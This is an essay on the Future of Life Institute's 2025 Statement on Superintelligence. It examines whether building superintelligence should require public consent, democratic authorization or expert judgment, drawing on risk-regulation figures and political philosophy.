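# Public support as a condition for building superintelligence

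## The demand that superintelligence wait for public support

Superintelligence is AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies have said they aim to build it within the coming decade. Most of the argument over that plan has been about whether anyone could control such a system, and what would happen if nobody could. In October 2025, a large and politically mixed group also demanded public consent, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until the public, as well as scientists, agreed to end it.

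The demand comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025. The institute is a US nonprofit, founded in 2014, that campaigns on the extreme risks of powerful technologies. Apart from a short preamble, the Statement consists of its signatories' call for a ban on developing superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the project must also have "strong public buy-in".

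The ban would stay until both conditions are met. It would stand if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public remained hostile, or if the public were keen but scientists were divided. The preamble suggests why public support is a separate condition. The fears it lists range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction, and good engineering would remove only some of them. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could still leave most people without paid work, or give its owner more power than any government has had. Computer scientists have no special authority on whether that would be acceptable.

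Some readers missed this half of the demand. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported the letter for Fortune as a call for a ban until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable", and did not mention the public. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent signatory, also described only the safety condition when he called the Statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". Hardin (2026) quotes him in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which is the institute's launch press release under a later date.

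### Who signed

The list drew notice for its breadth. It includes Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. Other signatories include evangelical leaders, a former president of Ireland, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The leaders of those companies did not, according to *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, an industry newsletter item reposted by Stephen's Lighthouse.

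The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatures on launch day. By that evening the Future of Life Institute claimed over 15,000. The count was 32,214 when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a signatory, wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* later in October, and the institute's newsletter soon gave almost 65,000. Growth then slowed, at least on the Statement's own website, which showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of all its open letters gives 134,015 signatories for the same Statement. Neither page explains the difference.

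The discrepancy hardly matters for the question of public support. Even the larger number is fewer than two in every 100,000 people alive, and the signatories selected themselves, so the list can't show whether the general public agrees or disagrees.

### Two earlier letters without the condition

The demand for public support was new in 2025. Two and a half years earlier, the same institute had published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said that the decision whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Its condition for going ahead, however, was confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, with no requirement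 for public approval. It left the writing of safety protocols to the laboratories and independent experts, and its call for the pause to be "public and verifiable" was a demand for openness.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, says in a single sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't call for a ban or a pause, so it didn't need conditions for lifting one. Perhaps for that reason, the heads of the companies were able to sign it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz argues that the 2025 Statement is more prescriptive than this one but less so than the earlier call for an immediate pause, since on his reading it would only stop work with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence.

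The condition has since reappeared in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is endorsed by trade unions, faith groups and civic organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers and Common Cause. Ekō's signing page, *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions almost word for word, including "strong public buy-in". Other campaigners do not set this condition. For example, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a statement promoted by popular video creators, calls for a worldwide slowdown by international agreement.

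### What the developers had promised

The idea that the public should decide came early from inside the AI industry. Altman voiced it in a New Yorker interview in 2016, less than a year after OpenAI's founding. He said OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect the members of a board to govern AI, as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*. The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* also quotes him as saying that if he were not part of the project, he would be asking "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" That question is a fair statement of the case for the second condition, which would bind his own company.

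By 2023 the promise had become official but vaguer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI hoped that the world's institutions would eventually agree on "extremely wide bounds" for the use of AI, and said that meanwhile it would run "experiments for external input". In May, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most powerful systems, and decisions about deploying them, "must have strong public oversight", and that people everywhere should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults" of AI. They admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. A month later Altman went further. He said people should not trust OpenAI if years passed and it had "not figured out how to start democratizing control", according to *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly* (2023),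 a letter from advocates who tried to hold him to his word.

These passages show that OpenAI's leaders accepted the public's claim to decide how AI systems behave once they exist, through limits and default settings, but not whether to build superintelligence at all. In the same May essay, OpenAI's founders argued that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop its creation, because costs were falling, more developers were joining in, and only something like global surveillance could enforce a halt. The 2025 signatories want the public to have much more power than this, including the power to refuse the project.

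### What "buy-in" could mean

In business English, "buy-in" usually means going along with a plan somebody else has drawn up. The Statement does not define the term, and its supporters paraphrase it differently. In the press release, Hardin writes of both "public buy-in" and "broad public consent", while Bengio wants the public to have "a much stronger say". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains in the same release that no developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK". He adds that the institute did ask, apparently meaning the poll of Americans it published alongside the Statement.

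These phrases can mean at least five different things. The least demanding is consultation. A planning office has consulted residents if it invites comments on a new road and reads them, even if it then builds the road regardless. A lack of objection is a little more demanding, but silence is hard to interpret because people may be content, may never have heard of the project, or may think protest useless. Support is a favourable attitude, which pollsters can measure. It can be broad without anyone having decided anything, and it can be gone a year later.

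Unlike attitudes, individual consent and democratic authorization change what other people are entitled to do. A patient who consents to an operation waives her own right not to be cut, but not her neighbour's. Democratic authorization is a collective decision made by an accepted procedure. It binds even those who voted against it, so a citizen can owe a tax that he opposed at every stage. Either can exist without support, since people consent to operations they dread and obey laws they dislike. The choice between the two matters a great deal for superintelligence. If every person on Earth had to consent and one in a thousand refused, about eight million people could each block it. Under majority vote, the result would bind those eight million despite their opposition.

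The developers' proposals and remarks can be sorted the same way. OpenAI's "experiments for external input" would be consultation, and Altman's elected board would be authorization through representatives. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says he heard things inside the company like "We need to sell the public on AGI", for fear that people would otherwise get angry and not let the company build it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) A company that reasons this way needs the public not to object, and whether people have actually agreed is secondary.

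Some defenders think the vagueness does no harm. The policy analyst Dean Ball had objected that any worked-out version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This seems right as a defence of starting a ban, but it is less convincing about ending one. Campaigners against child labour were not setting terms on which it might return, whereas the Statement sets such terms for superintelligence. Before the ban could end, an official would have to certify that strong public buy-in existed, and would need to know what to count.

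### Agreement to what?

The phrase also leaves open what the public would be supporting. Since the prohibition covers development, the natural reading is that the public would be giving permission to develop. People would then have to decide before the system existed, when nobody could describe it in much detail. OpenAI's founders instead mentioned public oversight of deployment, by which point there would be a finished system to examine. But if the worst danger is that developers lose control of a system while training or testing it, a vote on deployment would come too late to prevent it.

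Agreement might also depend on the level of risk. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe may well refuse a one-in-a-hundred chance, so if she says yes without being told the odds, it is unclear what risk she has accepted. Her answer might also depend on who would control the system. She might welcome a superintelligence run under an international inspectorate, which OpenAI's founders proposed on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and reject an identical one controlled by a single company or a rival state. A yes-or-no question about "superintelligence" does not separate these conditions, so two people who both answer yes might have agreed to quite different things.

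### Four views of the condition

How strict the condition seems, and whether it seems justified, depends on which of these meanings a person has in mind.

Some argue that the people exposed to the risk of superintelligence must agree to it. They model this agreement on individual consent and see public support as the closest thing to it that billions of people could give. Others share this concern but conclude that no vote could be enough, because a majority cannot waive the claims of those who refuse, and people not yet born cannot vote.

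Others would leave the decision to elected governments and their expert advisers. In their view, the public already authorizes risky technologies through its ordinary institutions, and a separate test of public opinion would only add confusion.

The remaining view is that no such condition should exist. Ball objects to the ban as a whole. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his position, enforcing it would take a global organisation "with essentially unchecked power", which would be worse than the danger. A reader commenting under the same post objected to the two conditions themselves, asking whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met them.

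## The case that people exposed to the risk must agree to it

Russell spoke only of safety measures in the institute's press release, but elsewhere he has also complained about the lack of permission. In an interview recounted on the blog Neural Horizons, he said the heads of the AI companies are "playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, without our permission". He used the same image at a summit in New Delhi and accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for allowing it, according to *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026).

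Bengio's call for a stronger public say is milder. Tegmark stresses the loss of control. He told Democracy Now! that the smarter species tends to dominate, which is why humans are not the ones in cages. People inside the industry have also objected. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Coxon's view that private companies should not decide alone to take such a risk.

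Russian roulette is a well-chosen comparison. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. It clicks, and he goes home. The stranger wakes up unharmed, yet most people would say that he wronged her. If they are right, a developer could wrong the public even if superintelligence turned out well. The argument has three premises:

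1. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to a grave risk of death, or of losing control over their own future.
2. Nobody may expose other people to a grave risk without their agreement.
3. People have not agreed to this risk.

So nobody may build superintelligence now, and the Statement's second condition is a way for people to give the missing agreement.

The third premise is the easiest to defend. Using a chatbot hardly amounts to accepting a far more dangerous system later, and people who have never used one would face the same danger. The objection that citizens agreed indirectly, by electing governments that permit the work, applies to the second premise instead, because it replaces a person's own agreement with her government's.

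Critics more often attack the first premise. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight back with other AIs. He worries more about humans using AI to hurt each other. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, goes further and calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. But the first premise does not require disaster to be likely. A one-in-six chance is enough to condemn the man with the revolver, and a much smaller chance might be enough too.

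### What a 10% risk amounts to

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but said that current risks are low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, 2026). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. Tegmark estimates a 90% chance that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

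Other researchers are less gloomy, and most respondents to one 2023 survey put the risk below 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites the survey, in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. All of these figures are personal judgments, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate the risk.

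A 10% chance of extinction is a 1-in-10 risk of death for every person alive. Safety regulators usually set limits on yearly risk. If the 10% is spread evenly over ten years, the yearly risk *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *r* is about 0.0105, or 1 in 95.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published limits on the risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Under these limits, a member of the public should face at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year from a risk imposed "in the wider interest of society". HSE treats an annual risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In 2025 HSE confirmed it had no intention of changing the principles behind these limits.

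| Chance of extinction within ten years | Each person's risk of death per year | Multiple of the British limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 in 95 | 105 |
| 50% | 1 in 15 | 670 |

At the British limit, a person would take more than a thousand years to build up a 10% chance of being killed. By this standard, even someone who thinks that the doomsayers exaggerate a hundredfold, and that the real figure is 0.1%, is describing a risk at the very edge of what a regulator would tolerate. Tolerating a risk also doesn't mean being content with it. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that people put up with a tolerable risk for its benefits, while operators keep reducing it where they reasonably can.

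HSE also regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. If that limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the chance of extinction would have to be below 1 in 800 billion a year. Nobody could show that a risk is that low, and HSE meant the rule only for major industrial sites. But the gap between that limit and a 10% risk helps explain why Scher and colleagues call accepting such a risk "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks".

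The comparison gives less support to the second premise, because HSE does not ask the people at risk for permission. It would rule out an activity above the limit in all but exceptional cases, even if the neighbours wanted it, and it can allow one below the limit that some of them oppose. Its 50-death rule goes back to the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after Parliament had discussed it. The only hint that consent matters is that HSE's limit for workers is ten times as high as for the public, perhaps because workers have some choice about their jobs. So the numbers show that a 10% risk is grave and support the Statement's safety condition, but they don't establish that anyone must agree to the risk.

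### When imposing a risk wrongs someone

Philosophers have found it hard to say when a person needs permission to put others at risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, who believed that individuals have rights that nobody may violate for the greater good, asked how likely an act must be to violate a right before the risk itself counts as a violation. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive a car or light a stove, because either might kill a passer-by, but if the harm must be certain, people may play Russian roulette on others. Nozick saw no natural place to draw the line between these extremes, at least for a theory on which stealing even a penny violates a right.

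He considered letting people take risks with others as long as they compensated anyone they hurt. This works tolerably well for minor damage, such as a dented car. However, he noted that no payment can make up for some injuries, and that people would live in fear if others could freely injure them for a price. Both points apply fully to extinction, which would also leave no one to pay or receive compensation.

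Later writers tried to explain why ordinary risks are permissible. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, but that this right gives way when the risk is part of a fair social practice that works to their advantage. Driving is the standard example, since drivers endanger one another but all of them get to travel. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argued instead that the wrong of risk lies in the loss of safe options. A minefield takes away the safe routes across the land, even from someone who crosses it unhurt.

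Superintelligence fits Hansson's exception poorly. A handful of companies would impose the risk, and most people impose nothing similar in return. Whether most people would benefit depends on who controls the system. Supporters of superintelligence can answer that the benefits might include cures for most diseases. HSE accepts this kind of reasoning for electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more.

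The benefits would have to be very large to justify the risk, though. HSE puts the average risk of death over a lifetime at about 1 in 100 a year. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years adds slightly more than that each year, so even if superintelligence abolished every other cause of death on its first day, the average person would be no safer during that decade. Survivors would continue to benefit afterwards, so a dying man might reasonably accept the risk, but a mother might just as reasonably refuse it for her ten-year-old, whose yearly risk of death in a rich country is nearer 1 in 10,000. Since the same risk can be worth taking for one person and terrible for another, it is hard to see how anyone could accept it on someone else's behalf.

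Medical research has the most developed rules for such cases. Under the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, the subject's voluntary consent is essential. Consent is not sufficient, though, because in modern practice an ethics committee must find the risk proportionate before researchers may ask people to volunteer. The Statement has the same structure, with scientists as the committee and the public as the subject. The Code also bars experiments likely to kill, except "perhaps" where the experimenters are subjects too. AI developers would be subjects of their own experiment, which is some evidence that they are sincere, but it does not mean that the other people exposed to the risk have consented.

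Unlike patients invited to join a drug trial, people could not opt out of the risk from superintelligence. Research rules do allow a few exceptions where individual consent is impossible. In the United States, doctors may test some emergency treatments on unconscious patients without consent, provided they consult the local community first. But those patients are already in mortal danger, stand to benefit directly, and cannot speak for themselves, whereas most people facing the risk from superintelligence are healthy and able to say whether they consent.

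### Can a majority agree for everyone?

Suppose the world holds a vote and 60% say yes. This would not satisfy the second premise, which requires each person's agreement, because one person's yes does not waive another's claim not to be put in danger. About 3.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people would be on the losing side (counting children in the same proportion). If there is a 10% risk that everyone dies, the expected number of deaths among people who refused is 330 million. When two thirds of the passengers on a bus choose a dangerous mountain road, the others can at least ask to get off, but people who vote against superintelligence would have no way to avoid the risk.

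In a story by Nozick, a slave belongs to a cruel master, then to a kinder one, and eventually to 10,000 masters who vote on what he must do and finally let him vote too. Nozick asks at what point the man stopped being a slave. It is hard to say that the man has consented to whatever the 10,000 decide, though readers may feel that he is free by the end.

Defenders of majority rule can reasonably reply that no procedure can give each person the outcome she wants, because superintelligence will exist either for everybody or for nobody. Requiring unanimity would let the most cautious person on Earth block it for everyone, including a dying man who wanted to take the gamble. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has argued that when people who must share a world disagree about it, giving each an equal vote is the way to treat them publicly as equals. A majority in favour of superintelligence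 would also carry the same risk of death that it imposed, unlike a majority that votes to take a minority's land.

Democracies have imposed risks greater than 1 in 10,000 on unwilling citizens. In the Second World War, 16 million Americans served in the armed forces, around 10 million of them as conscripts. About 405,000 of the 16 million died, or roughly 1 in 40. Few people think the government needed each conscript's consent.

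I don't think this shows that a vote is a form of consent. The conscript who objected never waived his claim not to be killed, and his government overrode it. Most people accept this because the procedure was fair and the country was in danger. The democratic reply therefore succeeds if fair authorization can justify overriding a claim that serious, which requires a strong reason as well as a fair vote. Fairness is also harder to achieve with superintelligence. A national vote would leave out most of the people at risk, contrary to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. And if the decision led to extinction, the losing side could not try to reverse it at the next election, as it can after an ordinary vote.

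### The argument for a permanent ban

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. They argue that if no vote can waive the claims of those who refuse, a ban that ends once the public supports building superintelligence is too weak, and the ban should be permanent. The Current Affairs headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* could sum up this view. Two signatories of the Statement come close to it in comments that Hardin quotes, although the text they signed allows the ban to end. The actor Stephen Fry expects superintelligence "by definition" to be a power humans could neither understand nor control. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary".

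The argument's premise is that only a person's own consent can waive her claim not to face a grave risk of death. Some of the world's eight billion people will always refuse, and infants cannot consent, so building superintelligence would always wrong somebody. A government may sometimes override such claims out of necessity, as it does in wartime, but there is no such necessity here. Moore and other signatories expect narrower AI tools to deliver the cures and most of the other benefits. A ban would deprive people only of a possible benefit, and a sick person's need does not normally entitle her to gamble with strangers' lives. Finally, a needless ban would be the lesser mistake because a later generation could repeal it, whereas nobody could undo the harm if permitting superintelligence proved fatal.

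This argument is strong while the risk is anywhere near 10%, but it becomes much weaker if the risk falls. Hardly anyone believes that a one-in-a-million risk requires everyone's consent, since that rule would also make electricity grids illegal. If researchers could reduce the danger from superintelligence to that level, some people's refusal would no longer justify a ban. So far, the argument supports a long ban rather than a permanent one.

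The ban's defenders need a further argument to make it permanent. They could argue, as Fry does, that a system so much more capable than people can never be safe. This might be true, but it is a prediction about engineering that nobody can yet confirm. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, but he would accept reducing the risk to a low enough level because never building one would have large drawbacks too. Defenders could instead argue that living at the mercy of a vastly superior mind is a loss of freedom, even if the mind is kind. No safety research could answer that objection, but it is much easier to dispute than the claim that killing people is wrong, and many people who fear extinction would not share it.

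### May people demand a ban before they can define it?

A permanent ban has the practical advantage that nobody has to work out when it ends. Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement, drew attention to this in the exchange that Mowshowitz collected. Ball wrote that if the Statement "had just said 'we shouldn't do this ever' I would have remained silent". He objected to a ban that lasts until somebody proves the technology safe, because he could not see how the existing research would proceed in the meantime. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought the release conditions were added as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban as well.

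Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI and psychiatry, answered Ball's wider complaint about vagueness. He argued that a vague statement of values is useful because it creates common knowledge. Each worried person learns that many others are worried too, and that those others also know this. He thought specific plans could come later. Ball granted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. When Tegmark made a comparison with child labour, Ball replied that restrictions on it are far easier to put into practice. Mowshowitz agreed that they are easier but wasn't convinced that this mattered.

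A person can object to being put at risk without designing a world regulator, just as a patient can refuse an operation without drafting the hospital's consent form. Alexander and Tegmark are right that, if the consent argument is sound, those who want to impose the risk must find an acceptable procedure. But if Ball is right that only an unchecked global body could enforce the ban, the ban would also expose people to a grave risk without asking them, and its supporters would owe them an explanation of how it would work. Another participant in the exchange disputed Ball's prediction, pointing out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power in this way.

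## The case for leaving the decision to elected governments and experts

Governments ban some dangerous technologies and license others without asking each citizen, and many people would treat superintelligence the same way. In their view, voters elect a government, which then decides, with expert advice, whether anyone may build it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter set out the general idea in 1942, describing democracy as a competition for votes whose winners then make the decisions. A government acting on this view could still ban superintelligence, even permanently, but it wouldn't need a separate test of public support before lifting a ban.

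In 2026 the leaders of AI companies often called for AI to stay under democratic or human control. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026). Altman told the UN Security Council in September that powerful AI should stay under human control and international oversight. None of the three mentioned a direct vote in these remarks.

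Amodei's version gives governments a smaller role than it seems to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes "Democratic Coordination", in which AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law requires it. "Democratic" describes the countries, and citizens would get no new part in the decision, though he hopes a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

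The journalist Garrison Lovely objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that a democratic process would begin with whether to build the technology at all. Lovely also quotes a television interview in which Amodei favoured "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments but called it "the work of years". Amodei had written in June that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might be only a year or two away. A government has not really made the decision if it can set the speed but cannot refuse, or if it acts only after the system exists. The arguments below are better tested on a government that can refuse.

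### Licensing without a popular vote

The simplest argument is division of labour. A patient with high blood pressure has neither the time nor the training to study the trial data on a new drug, so she leaves that to a regulator, and nobody proposes putting the drug's approval to a referendum. Airline passengers rely on aviation authorities to check that the wings are strong enough. Someone who tried to judge every such risk herself would have little time for anything else, and would usually judge worse than the specialists.

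In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens current AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" and wants rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would check for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

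The comparison fits superintelligence less well. A patient can decline a drug, and regulators see it tested on volunteers before millions take it and can withdraw it afterwards. Regulators were also able to act after approving the Boeing 737 MAX, for which the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. When two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, regulators grounded the rest until Boeing had corrected the design. If a superintelligence escaped its developers' control, regulators might have no chance to correct the mistake. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", which threaten humanity as a whole, and that they may then need stricter rules.

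But stricter rules need not involve the public. Americans never voted on the atomic bomb, and most learned it existed when their government dropped one on Hiroshima.

Licensing agencies get their authority from elected politicians. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demands proof that a drug works because Congress, alarmed by the birth defects thalidomide had caused, required it by law in 1962. In November 2026 Amodei was still proposing principles for a law on frontier AI. Until a legislature passes one, an agency that ruled on superintelligence would lack the mandate that drug regulators have.

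### Who can lose their job

A minister who licenses a disastrous product can lose her job, but nobody can remove the voters who approve one in a referendum. When Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, the prime minister resigned even though he had campaigned to stay. A minister who may have to answer for the result also has much more reason to read the evidence than a single voter among millions.

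Events in American politics tested this argument in September 2026. After Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump rejected demands for greater oversight (PBS News, *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls*, 2026). Two weeks later the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

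On this view, an elected government made a choice and will be held accountable for it. But the Constitution bars Trump from a third term, and any harm might come years after the responsible officials have left office. Fear of losing the next election also does little to deter officials from risking a disaster that would kill everyone.

Elections also have the weakness that voters must choose a whole programme at once. Suppose party A would ban superintelligence and party B would permit it, and the two also disagree about taxes and health care. Each voter backs the party she agrees with on at least two of the three issues.

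| Share of voters | Prefers on superintelligence | Prefers on taxes | Prefers on health care | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | B | B | B |
| 20% | B | A | B | B |
| 20% | B | B | A | B |
| 40% | A | A | A | A |

Suppose party A would ban superintelligence and party B would permit it. If people vote for the party they agree with on most issues, party B can win 60% of the vote even though, on each issue, including the ban, 60% of voters prefer party A's position. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Real electorates are rarely divided so neatly, but a government can clearly win an election without public support for a particular policy.

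### Brennan's competence principle

The philosopher Jason Brennan cares more about how well people decide than about who can be dismissed. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines three juries in a criminal trial. One ignores the evidence, one relies on conspiracy theories, and one convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that the state may not enforce any of these verdicts, even if the defendant is guilty.

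He generalises this into the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to deprive citizens of life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their life prospects significantly, as a result of a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. The principle also covers incompetent decisions by normally competent bodies, so a jury that handled all its other cases well still wrongs the defendant whose case it handled incompetently.

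Brennan defends the principle partly on the ground that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk. A doctor who lets a witchdoctor choose a prescription from the letters in alphabet soup wrongs his patient, even if the drug turns out to be the right one. The man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger wrongs her for much the same reason. But Brennan concludes that whoever decides must take proper care, while the conclusion of the consent argument is that the person at risk must agree.

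The principle seems to rule out a referendum on superintelligence if most voters would ignore the evidence, though whether they would is a factual question. But the principle is awkward for defenders of elected government, because Brennan uses it to argue that universal suffrage is unjust and that only citizens who can show sufficient competence should vote, a system he calls moderate epistocracy. Anyone who uses it to argue against a referendum has to explain why the same voters may choose the president.

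*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* accepts that voters need more competence when the stakes are higher, but defends universal suffrage because restricting the vote cannot guarantee a competent decision. It places the burden of competence on political parties instead. If the parties are sound, voters can easily choose well enough between them. This argument would favour deciding on superintelligence through an election rather than a referendum, provided the parties' policies on it are sound.

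Brennan's wording also fits a ban better than a permission, because banning superintelligence means threatening developers with punishment and permitting it does not. Read literally, the principle requires competence from voters who want a ban but not from voters who would let the companies proceed. His concern about undue risk suggests that the principle should apply to both groups, and arguably to the companies' own decisions as well.

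### Himmelreich against wider participation

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, opposes the call to involve more people in more decisions about AI. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he argues that wider participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing governance, uses so many resources that it leads to injustice, and creates moral oversights of its own. He also thinks it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

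He objects to participation in AI governance generally, from design to deployment, and most of these objections are weaker when applied to a single decision about superintelligence. Letting the public vote on every change to a film recommendation system would waste a great deal of time, and it is unclear why such a system needs public authority. A system that might kill everyone does need it, and one decision would take far less time than permanent involvement in thousands. The objection that public participation is redundant is stronger, but only where existing institutions actually have the power to refuse. *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025) responds to eight sceptical arguments about democratizing AI, which it treats as misconceptions, but accepts that the idea may have drawbacks.

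### Who can say whether the risk is worth taking?

The main reply to this view is that experts can estimate the probability of disaster but have no special authority on whether the expected benefits justify the risk. Suppose the probability of disaster is *p*, and disaster would be *k* times as bad as success would be good. If we weight each outcome by its probability, building superintelligence is worthwhile only when *p* × *k* is less than 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be below 1/(1 + *k*).

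Suppose two people both accept an expert estimate that the risk is 1%. One sets *k* at 9 and would tolerate a risk of up to 10%. The other sets it at 999, perhaps because he counts all the people who would never be born, and would tolerate only 0.1%. They therefore disagree about whether to go ahead, and no further research on AI could show that either is mistaken. A third person might reject the calculation because he thinks nobody may gamble with some people's lives for the benefit of others. Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, carries an essay on AI policy in general which similarly argues that technical expertise is not enough and that good collective decisions also need "value-based input".

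Physicists faced such a choice on everyone's behalf before the first atomic test in 1945, because some of them had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to the writer Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, later told her that he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. His training helped him judge whether the chance was that low, but it gave him no basis for accepting a chance of three in a million and rejecting one of thirty.

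This is a convincing reply to anyone who wants experts to decide alone. It is weaker against the case for elected governments, because politicians are supposed to supply the values while their advisers supply the facts. But Ostrogorski's paradox shows that a government may not know what its voters think about this particular risk, so it would learn more by asking them directly.

Defenders of government by experts and officials can answer that facts and values are hard to separate. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough before they accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should want stronger evidence that a drug is not toxic than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can simply report a probability and let others decide what to do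 about it.

Jeffrey's solution is hard to apply to superintelligence because estimating the risk already involves judgment. A researcher who puts the risk of disaster at 10% has decided whether a world in which people survive but have no power counts as a disaster. She has also decided how much to allow for dangers nobody has thought of.

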